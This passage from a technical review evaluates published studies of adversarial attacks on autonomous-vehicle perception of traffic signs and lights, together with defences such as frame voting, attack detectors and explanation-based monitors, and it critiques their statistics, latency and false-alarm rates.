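The paper's breakdown of the remaining errors suggests that weather and poor visibility cause most of them. The defended system still failed on 548 of 3,012 signs and lights. The paper attributes 142 of these failures to combined rain, fog and darkness, 98 to heavy occlusion, 87 to the voting delay at high speed and 76 to glare. The other 145 involve unfamiliar, distant or crowded signs. None of these categories is an attack, but another table gives the same two rates, 37.4% and 18.2%, for the PGD attack alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from resisting attacks.

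The headline rate also combines signs and lights. With the defence, the system failed on 22.3% of signs and 14.1% of lights, but the paper doesn't give separate rates for the undefended system. Average precision can be compared with and without the defence. For red lights, it fell from 91.2% on clean images to 73.6% on disturbed ones, and the defence raised it to 85.4%. For stop signs, it fell from 89.3% to 62.4%, and the defence raised it to 82.1%.

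The remaining errors are more dangerous on average, because the defence cut errors overall by 51% but high-risk misreadings by only 32%. The defended system still read a red light as green in 76 cases, which can send a car into cross traffic. The separate failure rates imply that about half of the 3,012 objects were lights, with roughly 212 failures among them, so these misreadings made up more than a third of the failures on lights.

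A longer vote lowers the error rate but delays the reading. The distances below are calculated from the published delays.

| Frames in the vote | Delay | Distance travelled at 50 km/h | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 ms | 1.4 m | 21.4% |
| 5 | 167 ms | 2.3 m | 19.1% |
| 7 | 233 ms | 3.2 m | 18.2% |
| 15 | 500 ms | 6.9 m | 17.8% |
| 30 | 1,000 ms | 13.9 m | 17.6% |

Joshi and colleagues stop at seven frames because voting over more frames adds little. But the clips last only one second, while the disturbances are supposed to last two to five seconds, so a clip can end before the system has time to recover. It is also unclear how many errors the delay caused. Its share of highway errors is 12.0% in one table but 24.1% in the text.

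Another table, which tests the colour reduction on its own, is hard to explain because accuracy is higher on disturbed images than on clean ones at every setting that removes colour levels. This makes it difficult to say how much the defence reduces accuracy on an ordinary drive.

### Adaptive attacks and fifteen recaptured scenes

Joshi and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence, which few studies of signs or lights have done. One attack extended PGD to account for the defence, which cut the attack's success rate from 42.1% of objects to 26.4%. The other used a single pattern optimised over seven-frame windows to work despite the vote, and the defence cut its success rate from 39.8% to 23.7%.

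The defence therefore remains partly effective against an informed attacker, although both attacks edited stored images. The results do not show which layer provides the protection, and they again combine signs and lights.

To test whether synthetic disturbances resemble real ones, the researchers recreated 15 of them with printed signs and photographed each three times. They used rain, glare, dirt and objects in front of the sign, but no adversarial patches, traffic lights or moving vehicles. The network failed on 31.2% of the synthetic versions and 28.7% of the physical ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

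That does not establish that the two match, because the researchers estimate that the test had only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference of less than five points. The published margins of about three points either way also look too narrow. With 45 independent photographs, the margin would be about 13 points, and a margin of three would require more than 800 photographs. Joshi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and recommend testing more than 100 scenarios before anyone relies on such a comparison.

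### Attacks on simulated cars

Stored clips can't show how one mistake changes what the car sees next. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) ran closed-loop tests of two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. Both are end-to-end systems, which learn to turn sensor data into driving commands without separately trained modules for signs, lights and planning.

The three attacks disturb the whole camera image rather than targeting a sign or light. The first imitates sound waves that disrupt the camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. The second imitates electromagnetic interference, which adds coloured strips. The third adds a faint pattern that makes object detectors detect objects that aren't there. The attacker has no access to the driving system, and the LiDAR and other sensors work normally.

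Each system drove a 1,130-metre route in dense traffic. Its driving score is the percentage of the route it completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.7 for running a red light and 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. The table shows the results for the blur attack.

| System | Frames blurred | Route completed | Collisions | Red lights run | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
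| Transfuser | None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Transfuser | Every frame | 65% | 11 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Transfuser | Every 4th | 100% | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| Transfuser | Every 11th | 100% | 2 | 0 | 36 |
| Interfuser | None | 74% | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| Interfuser | Every frame | 9% | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Interfuser | Every 4th | 75% | 1 | 1 | 26 |
| Interfuser | Every 11th | 100% | 0 | 1 | 70 |

Both systems collided or ran a red light even when the attack blurred only every eleventh frame, about two frames a second. Across the blur and false-object attacks, Interfuser ran a red light at eight of the nine settings and Transfuser at two. Neither did so without an attack. An attacker can cause red-light violations without targeting the light, and a check limited to the region around the light might miss the cause.

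Some of this does not show in the driving score. Interfuser scored 74 without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. It scored 70 when it finished the route but ran a red light. Under the strongest continuous interference, Transfuser got stuck after about 3 metres with no recorded violation, so it scored 0.3, hardly better than its score for the drive with 11 collisions.

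The figures also look like single runs on a single route. Medium-strength interference in every fourth frame left Transfuser with a perfect score, while the same interference in every eleventh frame reduced its score to 21.6. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the strips cover something important, and acknowledge some randomness in the simulator. The experiment shows that such attacks can cause serious failures, but it isn't a reliable basis for ranking the attacks.

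### An attack detector with attention inside

The second half of the study presents an attack detector, also called AD2. It receives images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. A small convolutional network turns each image into a list of 64 numbers. One attention layer compares the three cameras, and another compares the two moments. A classifier then labels the current images as clean or as one of the three attacks.

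Attention calculates how strongly each item in a set should influence the others. AD2 uses it to learn, for example, that the left and centre cameras normally agree where their views overlap. Nobody inspects the attention weights to see why an image raised an alarm, so AD2 is not an explanation-based defence. Displaying the weights would not necessarily make it one, because the review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes attention-based explanations as unreliable.

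AD2 correctly labelled all 4,450 test samples, of which 1,780 were clean, and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics processor. Even if the clean samples were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.17%, or one false alarm every 30 seconds at the simulator's 20 frames a second. The samples all come from one simulated route, so they are not independent and the uncertainty is even larger.

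AD2 had also trained on the same three attacks. When Sahu and colleagues tried to separate attacked images from clean ones without training the software on examples of the attacks, only the blurred images stood out. Images with coloured strips or false-object patterns were mixed in with the clean ones. It is unknown how well AD2 would work against a fourth kind of attack, or against a printed patch beside a traffic light.

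The cars in the closed-loop tests drove without AD2, which was run only on recorded frames. Sahu and colleagues suggest that an alarm could trigger a safe stop or a backup controller, but leave this to future work.

The AD2 paper reports no tests of adaptive attacks, which it describes as difficult because the attacker would need very precise sound or radio patterns in a noisy environment. That argument is reasonable for the blur and interference attacks, but it doesn't apply to the false-object attack, which edits the digital image directly and could be optimised against AD2 as well.

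### ThirdEye: predicting failures from heat maps

ThirdEye is much closer to the defence this report covers, because it monitors explanations while a car is driving. It makes a heat map of the image regions behind each steering decision, reduces the map to a score, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds the range found in normal driving. Its best version scores how much the map changes from one frame to the next.

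*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared ThirdEye with other monitors in a simulator. The car drove at 30 mph and only had to stay in its lane. It failed 265 times, because of rain, snow, fog or darkness, or because the researchers had deliberately given it a badly trained network. They did not test attacks, traffic signs or traffic lights.

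A monitor succeeded if it raised an alarm up to three seconds before the car left the road. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in the same simulator suggesting that three seconds is enough to prevent the failure at this speed. SelfOracle, one of the rival monitors, uses an autoencoder to spot unusual images. The ensembles are groups of networks trained from different random starting points, and they raise an alarm when the networks' predictions disagree.

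| Monitor | Precision | Recall | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | about 260 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 12.8 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 17.7 ms |

ThirdEye predicted most failures, but three out of four alarms were false. Grewal and colleagues say it took 105 times as long as the ensembles. The table gives 260 milliseconds, assuming they mean the smallest ensemble. They ran every monitor on an ordinary processor, so a graphics processor would probably reduce the delay.

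One result does favour explanations. When a badly trained network caused the failures, ThirdEye predicted 95% of them and SelfOracle only 57%. SelfOracle analyses only the image, which in these tests showed an ordinary sunny road. An attack with faint noise also leaves the image looking normal while the network goes wrong, so a monitor that analyses the inside of the network might have an advantage.

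The small ensemble did almost as well on the same failures, at 92%, with no false alarms. But this result is little evidence of how well it would detect attacks, because an image that fools one member may fool them all into predicting the same wrong steering angle. A natural next experiment would be to test ThirdEye and the ensembles on attacked images in the same simulator.

### A stop sign recognised too late

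In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on a stop sign in a closed loop. They changed the sign's surface in the CARLA simulator, using patterns modelled on published attacks, and drove a simulated car towards it at 85 km/h. The car braked at a constant rate once its object detector had detected the sign with enough confidence.

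With a clean sign, the car stopped about 4 metres before the sign. With the most effective pattern, it braked too late and stopped about 10 metres past the sign. The stopping points were 14.6 metres apart, which corresponds to a delay of about 0.6 seconds at that speed if the braking was the same. The attack might well have failed in a test on close-up photographs, since the car eventually recognised the sign.

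The example also shows why a defence has to be fast. A seven-frame vote takes 0.23 seconds, during which a car at 85 km/h travels 5.5 metres. If the vote were added to this car with no other change, the car would stop more than a metre past the sign, even if the sign were clean.

Romano Martinez and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither detects the attack. The first estimates the distance to the sign from the height of its box in the image and brakes as hard as necessary:

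$$a=\frac{v^2}{2d}$$

Here v is the speed and d the distance. The second remedy adds a side camera and brakes fully when that camera finds a stop sign. The car stopped 7 metres before the attacked sign with the first remedy and 3 metres before it with the second.

They then used both remedies together on other simulated roads and call the results reliable, but in one test the car may have stopped beyond the sign. The attacked sign was far from the road in that test, and the car began to brake 25.6 metres from the sign and took 2.55 seconds to stop. If it was again travelling at 85 km/h and slowed evenly, it needed about 30 metres to stop. The paper doesn't give the stopping position.

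The study also does not report a false-alarm rate. Braking fully for any stop sign visible to a side camera could be dangerous if the sign applies to another road. The patterns were fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew about the side camera could design one that also works from the side.

### A patched sign photographed at four distances

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* tested its training method, which teaches a classifier with written descriptions of signs, on a real 35 mph sign with printed patches attached. The test did not involve a moving car. Classifiers trained with the descriptions read the sign correctly in 12 of 16 cases, compared with 6 of 16 for ordinary training.

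The 16 cases come from a single sign photographed at four distances, with each photograph read by four networks. The cases are far from independent, since an awkward reflection in one photograph could affect all four networks' readings. The greatest distance was 4.6 metres, which a car at 35 mph covers in 0.3 seconds, so the photographs don't cover the part of the approach where the car still has time to adjust its speed.

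The improvement of 37.5 percentage points is also much larger than in the study's own tests on stored images, where the method raised accuracy by 2 to 8 points with the same type of patch, depending on the network and dataset. Those tests used far more images, so their results are probably more reliable.

A practical advantage of the method is that the trained classifier runs as fast as before and raises no false alarms. But in these tests the attacker computed the patches on a different network from the ones that classified the sign, and the paper leaves adaptive attacks to future work.

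### Explanations compared with simpler checks

NoiseCAM, SentiNet and AmI have no published results on traffic lights or in a moving car among the tests described here, and ThirdEye's results concern lane-keeping without an attacker. A comparison with other defences therefore has to combine figures from quite different experiments:

| Check | Delay | False alarms | Result against an adaptive attack |
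|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | 2.5 s | 13.1% of clean signs | Patch evaded Grad-CAM in about 10% of ordinary photographs |
| NoiseCAM | Not stated | About 26% of unattacked signs | Not tested |
| Classifier's confidence | Almost none | At least 56% of unattacked signs | Not tested |
| Defence with frame voting, Joshi and colleagues | 167–233 ms | Raises no alarms | 24–26% of signs and lights still misread or missed |
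| Map of traffic lights | Not measured | Not measured | False position signals succeeded in all five simulated runs |
| AD2 | 0.16 ms | None in 1,780 simulated samples | Not tested |

Frame voting has the best evidence for signs and lights, because Joshi and colleagues tested it on both and against attackers who knew about it. It also needs little computation. A patch that causes the same error in frame after frame defeats the vote, but a saliency check has, in principle, many chances to find a patch that stays in view for two seconds.

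It therefore makes more sense to combine the two than to choose between them. Since a patch on a sign does not change as the car approaches, the car could run a slow saliency check once per sign instead of once per frame. This would work less well for a traffic light, which can change colour just after the check.

A map adds information from outside the image. In the ATLAS drive, this helped when the system missed a light or detected one that wasn't there, but not when it misread a red light as green. Confidence is the easiest check to add, but it doesn't catch wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence.

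### After the alarm

Few of these studies specify what the car should do when a reading is doubtful. Joshi and colleagues propose rules but have not tested them in a car. The car would enter a junction only after five consecutive frames had shown the same light with a confidence above 0.9. It would treat a doubtful stop sign as real. If confidence fell below 0.6, it would slow to 40 km/h and prompt a person to take over within 10 seconds.

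The rule for stop signs is sensible because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a missed one. The takeover rule is too slow for a junction, as a car at 40 km/h travels 111 metres in 10 seconds. A patch that causes a false green reading for a second would satisfy the rule for traffic lights if the reading was confident enough, because five frames last only 0.17 seconds.

That rule also conflicts with the defence's second layer. If red and green are the only likely labels, a confidence of 0.9 after the scores are divided by 3 requires an original confidence of 0.9986. The car might then stay stopped at many real green lights.

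Such caution may also make a car drive worse when it isn't under attack. Interfuser has a safety controller, which Sahu and colleagues credit for its smaller losses under attack, but it also stopped unnecessarily and completed only 74% of the route when nobody was attacking it.

Joshi and colleagues suggest a target of fewer than two unnecessary interventions per 100 kilometres. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, a car processes 216,000 frames over that distance, so a check on every frame could raise a false alarm on no more than about 0.001% of them. If the car instead checked each sign once and passed 500 signs, the limit would rise to 0.4%, but SentiNet's rate of 13.1% would still cause about 65 false alarms.
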